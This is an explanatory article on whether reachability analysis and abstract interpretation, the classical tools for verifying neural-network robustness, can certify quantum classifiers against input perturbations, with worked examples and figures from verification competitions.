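# Reachability analysis and abstract interpretation on quantum machine learning models: why they fall short and what is used instead

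## Quantum classifiers and the robustness property to be proved

Quantum machine learning trains quantum circuits to do jobs that neural networks do on ordinary computers, such as classifying inputs. Like neural networks, these circuits can change their answer when the input changes by an amount too small to matter. Some tools can prove that a neural network's answer stays the same near a given input. Reachability analysis computes, or encloses, all the outputs that a set of inputs can produce. Abstract interpretation runs the network on simple shapes that enclose sets of values, such as one interval per variable. Researchers disagree about whether either method is useful for quantum models. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *VeriQR*, a paper on the tool of that name, call both unsuitable because quantum states form a continuous, infinite set. Judging that claim requires stating precisely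 what a verifier has to prove, and about which inputs.

### States

A quantum bit, or qubit, in a pure state (a state known exactly) is a complex vector of length 1:

|ψ⟩ = a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, with |a|² + |b|² = 1.

Here |0⟩ and |1⟩ are the column vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the complex numbers a and b are called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². Multiplying the whole vector by a complex number of modulus 1, called an overall phase, doesn't change any measurement probability, so the original and multiplied vectors represent the same state. A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, so 8 qubits have 256 amplitudes and 20 qubits have about a million.

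Often nobody knows the pure state exactly. If the system is in |ψₖ⟩ with probability pₖ, it is in a mixed state, and its density matrix is

ρ = Σₖ pₖ |ψₖ⟩⟨ψₖ|,

where ⟨ψ| is the conjugate transpose of |ψ⟩. A density matrix is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalue) and its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is 1. A pure state is the special case with a single term.

Every density matrix of a single qubit has the form ρ = ½(I + xX + yY + zZ), where I is the identity, X, Y and Z are the 2×2 Pauli matrices, and the real vector r = (x, y, z), called the Bloch vector, has length at most 1. The states of a qubit therefore fill a solid ball. The pure states make up its surface, the Bloch sphere, with |0⟩ at the north pole, |1⟩ at the south pole and the equal superposition |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 on the equator. The mixed states lie inside, with the equal mixture of |0⟩ and |1⟩ at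 the centre.

Different mixtures can have the same Bloch vector. In *Verifying Fairness in Quantum Machine Learning*, Guan, Fang and Ying (2022) give the example of a qubit that is |0⟩ or |+⟩ with probability ½ each, and another that is |1⟩ with probability 1/6 and (3|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√10 with probability 5/6. The average Bloch vector is (½, 0, ½) for both, so their density matrices are equal and no measurement can distinguish the two preparations.

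### Channels and measurement

A quantum channel is a linear map from density matrices to density matrices. It covers both the gates of a circuit and the noise. A gate is a unitary matrix U and sends ρ to UρU†, where † marks the conjugate transpose; for one qubit this rotates the ball. A bit-flip channel applies X with probability p and otherwise does nothing,

ℰ(ρ) = (1 − p)ρ + pXρX,

which multiplies y and z by 1 − 2p and leaves x alone. Depolarising noise, (1 − p)ρ + pI/2, shrinks the whole ball towards its centre by the factor 1 − p. Chaining gates and noise gives another channel, so a circuit of any depth is still linear in ρ.

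A measurement turns the final state into a classical outcome. It consists of positive semidefinite matrices M_c, one per outcome c, that add up to the identity. Outcome c has probability tr(M_c ℰ(ρ)). For a single qubit measured along the z axis, the two probabilities are (1 + z)/2 and (1 − z)/2. Each run yields one outcome and disturbs the state, so estimating the probabilities takes many copies of the input. Lessons 9 to 11 of the textbook *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) cover density matrices, channels and measurements in detail.

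### The classifier and its inputs

A quantum classifier is a channel followed by a measurement, and its label is the most probable outcome. Guan and Ying (2026), in *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*, write it as a pair 𝒜 = (ℰ, {M_c}) with

𝒜(ρ) = argmax_c tr(M_c ℰ(ρ)).

Training adjusts the angles of the gates inside ℰ. Verification starts once training is over and ℰ is fixed.

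*Robustness Verification of Quantum Classifiers* (Guan, Fang and Ying, 2020) gives a minimal example. It takes two pure states in the x–z plane of the Bloch sphere, 1 and 1.23 radians from the north pole, and samples 800 training states and 200 validation states around them. The classifier rotates a state about the y axis by a trained angle, then measures along z. With a trained angle of 0.4835 radians, it labelled every sample correctly. The rotation moves the two central states to 1.4835 and 1.7135 radians, on either side of the equator at π/2 ≈ 1.5708, so the margin is thin. For the first central state, the more likely outcome has probability (1 + cos 1.4835)/2 ≈ 0.544. The label is correct because it depends only on the probabilities, but a single run returns the other outcome nearly half the time.

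These inputs are quantum data, meaning that they are quantum states from the start rather than encodings of classical numbers. The same authors also trained a classifier on the ground states (lowest-energy states) of a chain of six quantum spins to recognise a phase of matter. The other kind of input is classical data, which a circuit must first encode as a quantum state. Pira and Rebentrost (2026), in *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness*, list the common encodings. Basis encoding maps a bit string to the matching basis state, amplitude encoding writes a normalised vector into the amplitudes, and angle encoding turns each number into the rotation angle of a qubit. For handwritten digits, Guan and colleagues shrank each image to 16 × 16 pixels and used amplitude encoding, in which pixel xᵢ becomes the amplitude xᵢ/√(Σⱼ xⱼ²), so 256 pixels fit into 8 qubits. In the fairness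 paper, they instead gave each of the eight or nine features of a person or loan applicant its own qubit and rotated that qubit by an angle proportional to the feature.

An encoded input can change in the data or in the state, and the encoding determines how a distance in one translates into a distance in the other. The definitions below concern changes to the state.

### How far apart two states are

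"Close" needs a measure, and two are in common use. The trace distance is

T(ρ, σ) = ½ tr|ρ − σ|,

half the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of the difference. It runs from 0 for equal states to 1 for perfectly distinguishable ones. Suppose someone receives one copy of either ρ or σ, each equally likely, and may measure it once. The best possible guess is right with probability ½ + ½T, a result that *A Practical Introduction to Benchmarking and Characterization of Quantum Computers* (2024) traces to Helstrom. For single qubits T is half the ordinary distance between the Bloch vectors.

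The fidelity is

F(ρ, σ) = (tr √(√ρ σ √ρ))²,

which for two pure states reduces to |⟨ψ|φ⟩|². Some authors leave out the outer square, as *Multi-Armed Bandits and Quantum Channel Oracles* (2023) does, and published numbers are comparable only after a check of the convention. The infidelity, 1 − F, is 0 for equal states and 1 for perfectly distinguishable ones. For single qubits with Bloch vectors r and s,

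F = ½(1 + r·s + √((1 − |r|²)(1 − |s|²))).

Trace distance T and fidelity F satisfy 1 − √F ≤ T ≤ √(1 − F), and the upper bound is an equality for two pure states. Two pure states with infidelity 1 − F = 0.01 are therefore at trace distance 0.1, so for pure states a threshold of 0.01 on infidelity is much looser than the same threshold on trace distance. Gates leave both infidelity and trace distance unchanged, and no channel can increase either.

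Guan and colleagues argue for infidelity because a classifier needs many copies of its input anyway, to estimate the outcome probabilities, while the trace distance measures how well two states can be told apart from a single copy. For example, |0⟩ and the state with Bloch vector (0, 0, 0.8) have trace distance 0.1, and so do the centre of the ball and (0, 0, 0.2). With one copy, the best guess is therefore right 55% of the time for either pair. The infidelities, however, are 0.1 and about 0.01. When an experimenter measures along z, |0⟩ never gives outcome 1 while its partner gives it 10% of the time, so a single 1 identifies the partner. Distinguishing the other pair means telling a fair coin from a 60–40 coin, which takes about twenty times as many copies for the same small error. With two copies, the trace distances are 0.19 and 0.11. Audenaert, Calsamiglia and colleagues, in *The Quantum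 Chernoff Bound*, point out that the order can even reverse, so that the pair that is closer for one copy is further apart for two.

The theory behind the argument is their result that the smallest possible error in telling ρ from σ with N copies falls like exp(−ξN), with

ξ = −log min₀≤s≤1 tr(ρˢσ¹⁻ˢ).

For nearby states, ξ lies between half the infidelity and the full infidelity. Guan and colleagues use this to calculate how many copies are needed to meet one very strict error target. They find that an infidelity of 0.01 requires between 10,000 and 20,000 copies, while a trace distance of 0.01 could require anywhere from 10,051 to a million. Their appendix reverses the inequalities used to calculate the second range. Correcting them gives roughly 5,000 to 2 million, a wider range that helps their case.

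The argument makes infidelity a good stand-in for ξ, but the two coincide (up to a logarithm) only when one of the states is pure. *The quantum Chernoff bound as a measure of distinguishability between density matrices* (2007) adds that fidelity comes from an analysis in which the experimenter repeats the same measurement on each copy, whereas a joint measurement on all copies can extract more information. Still, infidelity is easy to compute, and laboratories already quote it. A single qubit that an experimenter can prepare with 99.99% fidelity suggests a threshold of 0.0001. To compare whole output distributions, the same three authors switched to the trace distance in their fairness paper, because it generalises the usual distance between probability distributions.

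### Local robustness

Take a correctly labelled input ρ and a threshold ε. A state σ is an ε-adversarial example of ρ if 1 − F(ρ, σ) ≤ ε and yet 𝒜(σ) ≠ 𝒜(ρ). The classifier is ε-robust at ρ if no such state exists, and this is local robustness. The share of a dataset's states at which a classifier is ε-robust is its robust accuracy. The robustness radius of ρ is the smallest infidelity at which the label can change:

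ε*(ρ) = inf { 1 − F(ρ, σ) : 𝒜(σ) ≠ 𝒜(ρ) }.

If no state receives a different label from ρ, the radius is infinite. Guan and Ying's definition mistakenly uses a supremum over the states with the same label as ρ, which measures how far away a state can be and still share that label. Their theorem on the radius correctly takes the minimum over states with another label.

The discrepancy is large for the one-qubit classifier. After the rotation, the first central state sits 0.0873 radians above the equator, and every state with the other label lies on the far side of the equatorial plane. Two pure states separated by an angle θ on the Bloch sphere have infidelity sin²(θ/2), and no mixed state on the far side is closer to the central state. The radius is therefore sin²(0.0436) ≈ 0.0019, whereas the misprinted formula would give 0.998. The second central state is further from the equator and has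 a radius of about 0.0051.

In these definitions, σ ranges over all density matrices. For one qubit, these form a three-dimensional ball. For n qubits, they form a convex body with 4ⁿ − 1 real dimensions, or 65,535 for the 8-qubit digit classifier. Restricting σ to pure states reduces this to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 dimensions, or 510 for 8 qubits, but the resulting set is a curved surface and is not convex. Both sets are infinite, but they differ greatly in how easily an algorithm can search them.

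### What perturbs the input

The definition applies however ρ became σ, including through an attack. Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks by whether they target the input, the circuit, the measurement or the hardware. Attacks on the input are the most common and alter either the classical data or the encoded state. Of the four kinds, robustness as defined here covers only input attacks. An attacker who inserts a malicious gate changes ℰ, so a proof about the original ℰ does not apply to the new one.

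The perturbation can also come from the environment. Heat, electromagnetic noise and cosmic rays disturb qubits, and Razavi-Far and colleagues put typical error rates between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand. Guan and colleagues regard the environment as the usual adversary of a quantum classifier, rather than a human as in classical machine learning. They ask for a guarantee against the worst state within the threshold because the experimenter does not know how the environment will disturb the state. Lin and colleagues associate pure states mainly with deliberate attacks embedded in the input, and mixed states with a wider range of situations that includes noise. Their tool lets the user choose between the two. A verifier accounts for noise inside the circuit separately, by including it in ℰ.

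A worst-case guarantee can be much stricter than ordinary noise requires. If depolarising noise with p = 0.1 acts on the first central state of the one-qubit example, the infidelity is 0.05, about 26 times the radius. The label does not change, because the noise shrinks the Bloch ball towards its centre and moves no state across the equator. But a miscalibrated preparation that rotates the same state by slightly more than 5 degrees in the wrong direction changes the label at an infidelity of only 0.0019. The radius therefore marks where failure first becomes possible, but noise of that size will not necessarily cause one.

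### Global robustness

Local robustness concerns one input at a time. Global robustness asks for good behaviour everywhere, and it compares output distributions where local robustness compares labels. A model is (ε, δ)-globally robust if every two states ρ and σ with T(ρ, σ) ≤ ε satisfy

½ Σ_c |tr(M_c ℰ(ρ)) − tr(M_c ℰ(σ))| ≤ δ.

The left-hand side is the total variation distance between the two output distributions. Guan and colleagues introduced the property as a form of fairness, under which a model must treat two similar loan applicants similarly.

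No classifier that can return two different labels is label-robust at every state. The set of states is connected, so such a classifier has a decision boundary, and states on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close. Output probabilities change gradually, so a model can satisfy a global bound on how fast they change. Lin and colleagues therefore pair the global property with regression models, which use the output distribution itself as the prediction, and the local property with classifiers.

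### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier takes a classifier, an input and a threshold ε, and either certifies the input as robust or does not. It is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input, and complete if it certifies every robust one. The first central state has radius 0.0019, so a sound verifier cannot certify it at ε = 0.003. At ε = 0.001, a complete verifier must certify it, but a verifier that is only sound might not. A verifier that is both sound and complete is called exact. An exact verifier exists for local robustness, and it works by solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem.

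The faster, approximate local test in Lin and colleagues' tool is sound but incomplete by the definitions above, although they call it "complete". It declares an input robust only when a sufficient condition holds, and it misses some robust inputs.

Reachability analysis with enclosures and abstract interpretation are both normally sound but incomplete. Each computes a set that contains every output the perturbed inputs can produce, usually along with some outputs that they cannot. If every output in the set has the right label, so does every real output. If some have another label, they may be real or may be artefacts of the enclosure, so the verifier cannot give a verdict. A loose enclosure therefore makes the verifier less complete but does not affect its soundness.

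## Does an infinite set of quantum states rule classical verifiers out?

Lin and colleagues make their claim in a list of the difficulties they met when building VeriQR. Quantum states form a continuum, so a verifier of global robustness has to account for infinitely many of them, whereas classical models mainly work with datasets of finitely many points. They conclude that this difference makes classical techniques, such as the reachability method and abstract interpretation, unsuitable for quantum systems, so they wrote VeriQR without building on any classical verifier. As worded, the claim is about global robustness, but they later present their solvers for local robustness as an answer to the same difficulty, so the claim needs testing for both properties.

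### The case for the claim

People who verify image classifiers usually check a small neighbourhood around each image in a test set. Global robustness instead concerns every pair of nearby states, so checking a finite sample of pairs cannot prove it by itself. Someone who wanted to prove a global property of a quantum model in 2024 therefore could not simply have used a tool built for perturbed images.

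Two years earlier, Guan and colleagues had given a more specific reason in their fairness paper. They discuss a classical verifier that searches for two similar individuals whom a model treats differently, using linear and integer constraints to describe the admissible individuals. The verifier is sound but generally incomplete. It is exact for linear models, though its running time can be exponential in the worst case. Quantum models are always linear, but they argue that searching a linear domain is ineffective in the quantum case because the constraints are nonlinear. They make this argument while discussing related work and report no measurements to support it.

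It is easy to see what they mean. The states of one qubit fill the Bloch ball, whose surface is curved. For n qubits, a density matrix has to satisfy

⟨v|ρ|v⟩ ≥ 0 for every vector |v⟩.

Each of these inequalities is linear in ρ, but there are infinitely many, and no finite subset describes the set of states exactly. For one qubit, keeping only the six inequalities along the coordinate axes turns the ball into a cube. The cube's corner (1, 1, 1) has length 1.73, so it is not a state. The infinity that matters is therefore the number of flat faces a polyhedron would need to match the set, not the number of points inside it.

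### How a classical verifier covers a continuum

A small neural network is enough to show what the classical methods do. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where ReLU(u) = max(0, u) is the most common nonlinear step in such networks. The network outputs the score s = h₁ − h₂ and assigns label A if s is positive and label B otherwise. At the input (1, 0.5) the neurons have the values 1.5 and 0.5, so s = 1 and the label is A. Does the label stay the same if each input may change by up to r?

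Interval analysis passes a box, which is one interval per variable, through the network. For r = 0.2, the inputs lie in [0.8, 1.2] and [0.3, 0.7]. Adding and subtracting the endpoints puts h₁ in [1.1, 1.9] and h₂ in [0.1, 0.9], so s lies in [0.2, 1.8]. Every score in that interval is positive, which proves that every input in the square gets label A. The proof takes only a few additions and subtractions, even though the square contains as many points as the set of all 8-qubit states (both have the cardinality of the continuum).

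For r = 0.3 the same calculation fails. h₁ lies in [0.9, 2.1], and x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.1, 1.1], which ReLU cuts to [0, 1.1]. The score interval is [−0.2, 2.1], which includes negative values that no real input produces. The lower end combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.7, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 1.3. The true range of the score is [0.4, 1.6], but the box does not record how h₁ and h₂ are related.

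One remedy is to split the input. Cutting the interval for x₁ at 1 gives two boxes, and interval analysis then gives s ≥ 0.1 on each. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same technique for shrinking an over-approximated output set. Verifiers that use branch and bound keep splitting until they can decide every piece.

Another remedy is a better shape. A zonotope is the image of a box under an affine map (a linear map plus a shift), so several coordinates can depend on the same underlying variables. Here the inputs are x₁ = 1 + 0.3e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.3e₂, with e₁ and e₂ each ranging over [−1, 1]. The first neuron is always active and becomes 1.5 + 0.3e₁ + 0.3e₂ exactly. The second crosses zero, so its ReLU needs an approximation. On [−0.1, 1.1], ReLU(u) always lies within 0.046 of the line 0.917u + 0.046, and a new variable e₃ stands for the error.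 Subtracting the two neurons gives

s = 0.996 + 0.025e₁ + 0.575e₂ − 0.046e₃,

which lies in [0.35, 1.64]. The dependence on e₁, which ruined the box, has almost cancelled.

Star sets go a step further. A star is a set of the form

{c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Pα ≤ q},

a centre plus combinations of fixed vectors whose coefficients satisfy linear constraints. A linear layer changes only the centre and the vectors and leaves the constraints alone, and the step is exact. At a ReLU whose input can have either sign, the verifier cuts the star in two. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) describes the branches: on the positive side nothing happens, and on the negative side the star collapses to zero in that coordinate. In the example, the positive branch gives scores from 0.4 to 1.6 and the negative branch from 1.4 to 1.6. Together they are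 the exact answer.

| Method, for r = 0.3 | Enclosure of the score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One box | [−0.2, 2.1] | none |
| Two boxes, split at x₁ = 1 | [0.1, 1.9] | label A proved |
| Zonotope | [0.35, 1.64] | label A proved |
| Star sets | [0.4, 1.6] | label A proved, range exact |

All four calculations are sound for the same reason. If γ(a) is the set of points that a shape a stands for, then each step f of the network has a counterpart f# on shapes with

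f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

Chaining such steps can add spurious outputs but cannot lose a real one. Nothing in the condition requires γ(a) to be finite.

### What these methods can handle

*AI²* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018), which Lin and colleagues cite for abstract interpretation, applied the method to deep networks of realistic size. It presents abstract interpretation as a way to obtain finite approximations of potentially infinite sets. In one example, an adversary may brighten any of 84 pixels in an image of a handwritten 8. With 64-bit numbers there are more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ such images, too many to run the network on each. A single zonotope describes all of them exactly, and passing it once through a convolutional network proved that the network labels every one an 8. Gehr and colleagues' tool also proved robustness properties of a network with 53,000 neurons. For fully connected networks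 with 1,200 neurons or more, it took minutes where Reluplex, an earlier solver based on logical constraints, took hours.

Reachability analysis developed alongside abstract interpretation. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) proves that if the inputs fill a union of polyhedra, so do the outputs of every ReLU layer. Computing the exact output set can require a lot of computation, because each ReLU may double the number of polyhedra. According to *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), a layer acting on N pixels can produce on the order of 2ᴺ star sets in the worst case, so the paper also gives an approximate algorithm that avoids splitting the sets. *NNV* (2020), which describes a tool offering both exact and approximate analysis, traces star sets back to the verification of large linear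 systems, where they exploit the superposition property. This origin counts against the claim that an infinite set of quantum states rules classical verifiers out, since quantum channels are linear systems too.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that gives an idea of the scale at which classical verifiers are now tested. It lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems. The largest image classifier has 138 million parameters, and some of its problems allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions and combines this with branch and bound. PyRAT, which its developers describe as a tool based on abstract interpretation, came third. NNV came fifth with star sets, and CORA came sixth with zonotope reachability.

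The previous year's results are better evidence than the benchmark list, which can include problems that no one has solved. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to another 1,082. PyRAT proved 1,074 properties and CORA 926. For a 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5% still timed out, including 14% of those for the worst of the six networks.

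Those failures have a known cause. Deciding whether a ReLU network violates a property is NP-complete, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify*, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every instance. One of the competition's benchmarks contains the core of the hardness proof. It turns a logical formula with v variables and c clauses into a network with c + 2v hidden neurons, which has a violating input exactly when the formula has a solution. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be zero forces x to be 0 or 1. One more neuron per clause checks that at least one of the clause's conditions holds.

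The difficulty therefore lies in the combinations of active and inactive neurons. Once those are fixed, the network is an affine map on a polyhedron, and linear programming can easily search its infinitely many points. A quantum channel has no ReLU and is linear in the density matrix, so the circuit lacks the feature that makes classical verification NP-complete. The quantum problem instead has a curved set of inputs and a dimension that grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

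### Finitely many centres, infinitely many neighbours

For local robustness, the contrast between finite datasets and infinite state spaces doesn't separate classical from quantum verification in the way the claim requires. Given a dataset of 100 images, a classical verifier has to certify a region of real vectors around each image, and each region is a continuum. Local verification of a quantum classifier has the same structure, and Lin and colleagues themselves report robust accuracy over a finite set of labelled states.

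An infinite input set does rule out proof by testing, because running a model on a finite list of inputs always leaves some unchecked. The 2025 competition included a tool of this kind, SobolBox, which samples the input region, searches for extreme outputs and answers "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls such answers high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox finished last of seven. In the main track, Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 SobolBox answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and 437 when they accepted counterexamples within a small numerical tolerance. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule. Reachability analysis and abstract interpretation are designed to avoid sampling.

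### Global properties

More of the claim is true for global robustness, the property it is about. Most classical benchmarks concern small regions around data points. The competition's cersyve benchmark, a set of control problems, is presented as an exception because the property has to hold everywhere in a bounded state space. Another benchmark takes the whole square [−2, 2]² as its input set. Neither needs a dataset, but both have few dimensions (at most six for cersyve and two for the square), so a verifier that splits its input can feasibly cover the space piece by piece.

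Global robustness also compares two runs of the model, and analyzing them separately can give a useless bound. Suppose the network from the worked example receives any two inputs in the unit square that differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. Interval analysis of each run puts both scores in [−1, 2], so it bounds their difference only by 3. A relational analysis tracks the difference between the runs as its own variable. Each sum x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ can differ by at most 0.2 between the runs, and ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the scores differ by at most 0.4. The true maximum is 0.2.

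Classical tools can therefore treat such properties, though support for them came late. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of the competition's specification language couldn't express a property that applies the same network twice. The second version, released in 2026, added support for such properties, and PyRAT's developers used relational zonotopes to handle the new problems. Even before that, one benchmark involved checking whether a larger input always gives a larger output, which is also a property of pairs. The fairness verifier that Guan and colleagues discussed in 2022 was a classical method for a global property over pairs of individuals. It was fair to say in 2024 that off-the-shelf tools were not ready for global robustness of quantum models, but the limits were in the tools and their specification language, since classical researchers had already treated infinite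 sets of pairs.

For quantum models, linearity makes the pairs easier to handle than in the ReLU example. The difference between two probabilities of outcome c is

tr(M_c ℰ(ρ)) − tr(M_c ℰ(σ)) = tr(M_c ℰ(ρ − σ)),

which depends on the two states only through ρ − σ. A verifier doesn't have to visit different parts of the state space at all, and VeriQR's own global algorithm, which works with eigenvalues, relies on this.

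### Why listing states is hopeless anyway

Even enumeration can support a proof about infinitely many quantum states, provided that every state is close to one on a finite list. No channel or measurement increases trace distance, so if two states are within 0.07 of each other, the probability of any outcome differs between them by at most 0.07. Suppose every pure state is within 0.07 of a listed state, and outcome 1 has probability at most 0.83 at every listed state. Then outcome 1 has probability at most 0.9 at every pure state. The same bound holds for mixed states, because the probability at a mixed state is an average of the probabilities at its pure components.

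This is practical for one qubit. The pure states within trace distance 0.07 of a given pure state form a cap on the Bloch sphere with a radius of about 8 degrees, and a few hundred such caps cover the sphere's infinitely many states.

The trouble starts when qubits are added. A pure state of n qubits is a unit vector with 2·2ⁿ real coordinates. Choose as many unit vectors as possible with all distances between them greater than δ. Every other unit vector then lies within δ of a chosen one, or there would be room for it too. Balls of radius δ/2 around the chosen vectors don't overlap, and they all fit into a ball of radius 1 + δ/2. Comparing volumes shows that the list has at most

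(1 + 2/δ)^(2·2ⁿ)

entries. For 8 qubits and δ = 0.07, which corresponds to an infidelity of about 0.005, the bound is 29.57⁵¹², or roughly 10⁷⁵³.

That upper bound alone doesn't show that enumeration is hopeless, since a much shorter list might suffice. A second volume argument rules this out. The probability that a uniformly random pure state of n qubits has infidelity at most η from a fixed state is exactly η^(2ⁿ−1). (For one qubit, this is the share of a sphere's surface covered by a spherical cap.) Each entry on the list therefore covers at most that share of all states, so the list needs at least (1/η)^(2ⁿ−1) entries. With η = 0.0049, that is about 200 entries for one qubit, 8.5 million for two, 10¹⁶ for three and 10⁵⁸⁹ for eight. The shortest list for eight qubits has between 10⁵⁸⁹ and 10⁷⁵³ entries, and both bounds are exponential in 2ⁿ.

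Even the states near a single input are too numerous to check region by region. Covering the 8-qubit pure states within infidelity 0.005 of one input takes at least 2²⁵⁵ (about 6 × 10⁷⁶) neighbourhoods of half that infidelity. Classical images have the same problem. Halving the allowed interval of every pixel in a 28 × 28 image divides one box into 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) smaller ones, yet classical verifiers handle the large box in a single pass. High dimension rules out enumeration in both fields. Whether it also rules out enclosures depends on how well the available shapes fit the set.

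### Obstacles that survive

Guan and colleagues' argument from nonlinear constraints is stronger than the argument from infinity, but it does not show that classical verifiers are unsuitable. A verifier may replace a curved set with a polyhedron that contains it, and any proof it then finds is valid. Gehr and colleagues remark that a set of zonotopes could closely enclose the rotated or shifted versions of an image, because only a few parameters describe them. However, a verifier that uses an enclosure loses completeness. The fairness verifier that was exact for linear models would no longer be exact, because it could return a violation at a point that is not a quantum state, such as the corner of the cube. How much completeness it loses depends on how tightly the enclosure fits. A convex solver can search the set of mixed states without replacing it with a polyhedron, because that set is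 convex, but the set of pure states is not.

Dimension is a different obstacle, which Lin and colleagues list separately as state explosion. It is less of a problem than it sounds at the sizes in their local experiments. An 8-qubit pure state has 512 real coordinates and an 8-qubit density matrix has 65,536, both fewer than the 150,528 inputs of the competition's largest image classifier. Pure states exceed that number at 17 qubits and density matrices at 9. At 20 qubits, a density matrix has about 10¹² real coordinates, which makes any method that writes it out in full impractical.

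The choice of distance also matters. Classical robustness problems usually let each pixel vary within its own interval, and a box describes that region exactly. A fidelity bound limits the total change instead, and a box fits the resulting region badly in high dimension. Consider the equal superposition of all 256 basis states of 8 qubits, in which every amplitude is 1/16 = 0.0625. The smallest box around all unit vectors within distance 0.07 lets the real and imaginary parts of each amplitude vary by almost 0.07, so every amplitude can change from 1/16 to i/16 or −i/16. If half the signs are positive and half negative, the new state is orthogonal to the original. A box meant to enclose states of infidelity up to 0.005 therefore includes one of infidelity 1, even before the analysis reaches the first gate. Classical images present the same problem when the allowed region is a Euclidean ball,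 because the box around it has corners just as far out.

This all assumes that the verifier must cover every state near the input. If the perturbation acts on classical data before the encoding, the set can be much smaller and simpler. For the 8-qubit digit classifier, intervals for the 256 pixels again form a box, which describes the permitted inputs exactly. The nonlinearity is then in the encoding. Amplitude encoding divides the vector by its length, and angle encoding uses sines and cosines, which α,β-CROWN already handles inside a network.

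## Interval analysis of quantum circuits and its loss of precision

In *Formal Verification of Variational Quantum Circuits*, Assolini, Marzari and colleagues (2025) at the University of Verona apply interval analysis, which Lin and colleagues had ruled out, to boxes of classical data. They push intervals through the encoding, the trained gates and the measurement of a variational circuit. They find that the method runs and is sound but gives loose bounds, and they attribute the looseness largely to normalisation. The squared moduli of a state's amplitudes must add up to 1, so the amplitudes depend on one another, and the intervals in a box don't capture that dependence.

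### An interval for every amplitude

Interval analysis replaces each number in a simulation of the circuit with an interval. Each of the 2ⁿ amplitudes of an n-qubit state gets one interval for its real part and one for its imaginary part. The qubits start in |0…0⟩, so at first every interval is a single point.

An encoding gate rotates a qubit by an angle taken from the data. For a rotation about the x axis, the matrix is

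Rx[x] = ( cos(x/2)  −i sin(x/2) ; −i sin(x/2)  cos(x/2) ),

with the semicolon separating the two rows. If x may lie anywhere between two values, each sine and cosine in the matrix becomes the interval of values it can take there. A trained gate is a matrix U of fixed numbers, and the new amplitude number j is Σₖ Uⱼₖaₖ, which interval arithmetic evaluates by multiplying and adding endpoints. For the measurement, the analysis squares the real and imaginary parts of each amplitude and adds them, which gives an interval for the probability of each outcome. The probability of a class is the sum over the outcomes that belong to it.

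The verifier certifies a label if the lower bound on its probability is above the upper bounds of all the others. If the intervals overlap, it returns every label that could be the most probable. Assolini and colleagues prove that the analysis is sound, for the same reason as in a neural network. The theorem contradicts the claim that such methods cannot be applied to quantum models, but it does not limit the width of the intervals.

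### Two rotations of one qubit

To measure the loss, Assolini and colleagues ask whether each step is exact. A step is exact if, given the smallest box around a set of states, it returns the smallest box around their images. (They use the word "complete", as is usual in abstract interpretation.)

Their smallest example rotates one qubit about the x axis by an input x near π/2, then by a fixed angle of π/2. They state that x may vary by 0.2, but their printed intervals match a variation of 0.5, so the numbers here use 0.5. After the first rotation the amplitudes are cos(x/2) and −i sin(x/2), and both the cosine and the sine lie in [0.510, 0.860]. This step is exact. The second rotation gives

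a₀ = (cos(x/2) − sin(x/2))/√2,  a₁ = −i (cos(x/2) + sin(x/2))/√2.

Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of a₀, [−0.247, 0.247], because the cosine is largest at the same x where the sine is smallest. For the imaginary part of a₁ it gives [−1.216, −0.722], which includes impossible values, since no amplitude can have a modulus above 1. The true range is [−1, −0.969]. The computed interval is about 16 times too wide because it combines the largest cosine with the largest sine, which no single x produces. The interval is also too wide with the stated variation of 0.2, at [−1.095, −0.895] against a true range of [−1, −0.995].

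The example rests on a lemma about the sum of the entries of a real vector with N entries and length 1. Each entry can be anything from −1 to 1, so interval arithmetic bounds the sum by N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most √N, which it reaches when all entries equal 1/√N. For the 256 amplitudes of 8 qubits, the two bounds are 256 and 16. Gates often compute such sums. For example, a Hadamard gate on every qubit turns the first amplitude into the sum of all amplitudes divided by √N. The result is at most 1 for every state, but interval arithmetic on the box around all real 8-qubit states gives a bound of 16.

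### How fast the boxes grow

The loss follows a simple rule. Write each interval as a centre c plus or minus a half-width w, and treat real and imaginary parts as separate coordinates, so that a gate U becomes a real matrix. Then the gate maps

c → Uc,  w → |U|w,

where |U| is U with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The centres move as a state would. The half-widths only ever add up, because the minus signs that make amplitudes cancel in U have disappeared from |U|.

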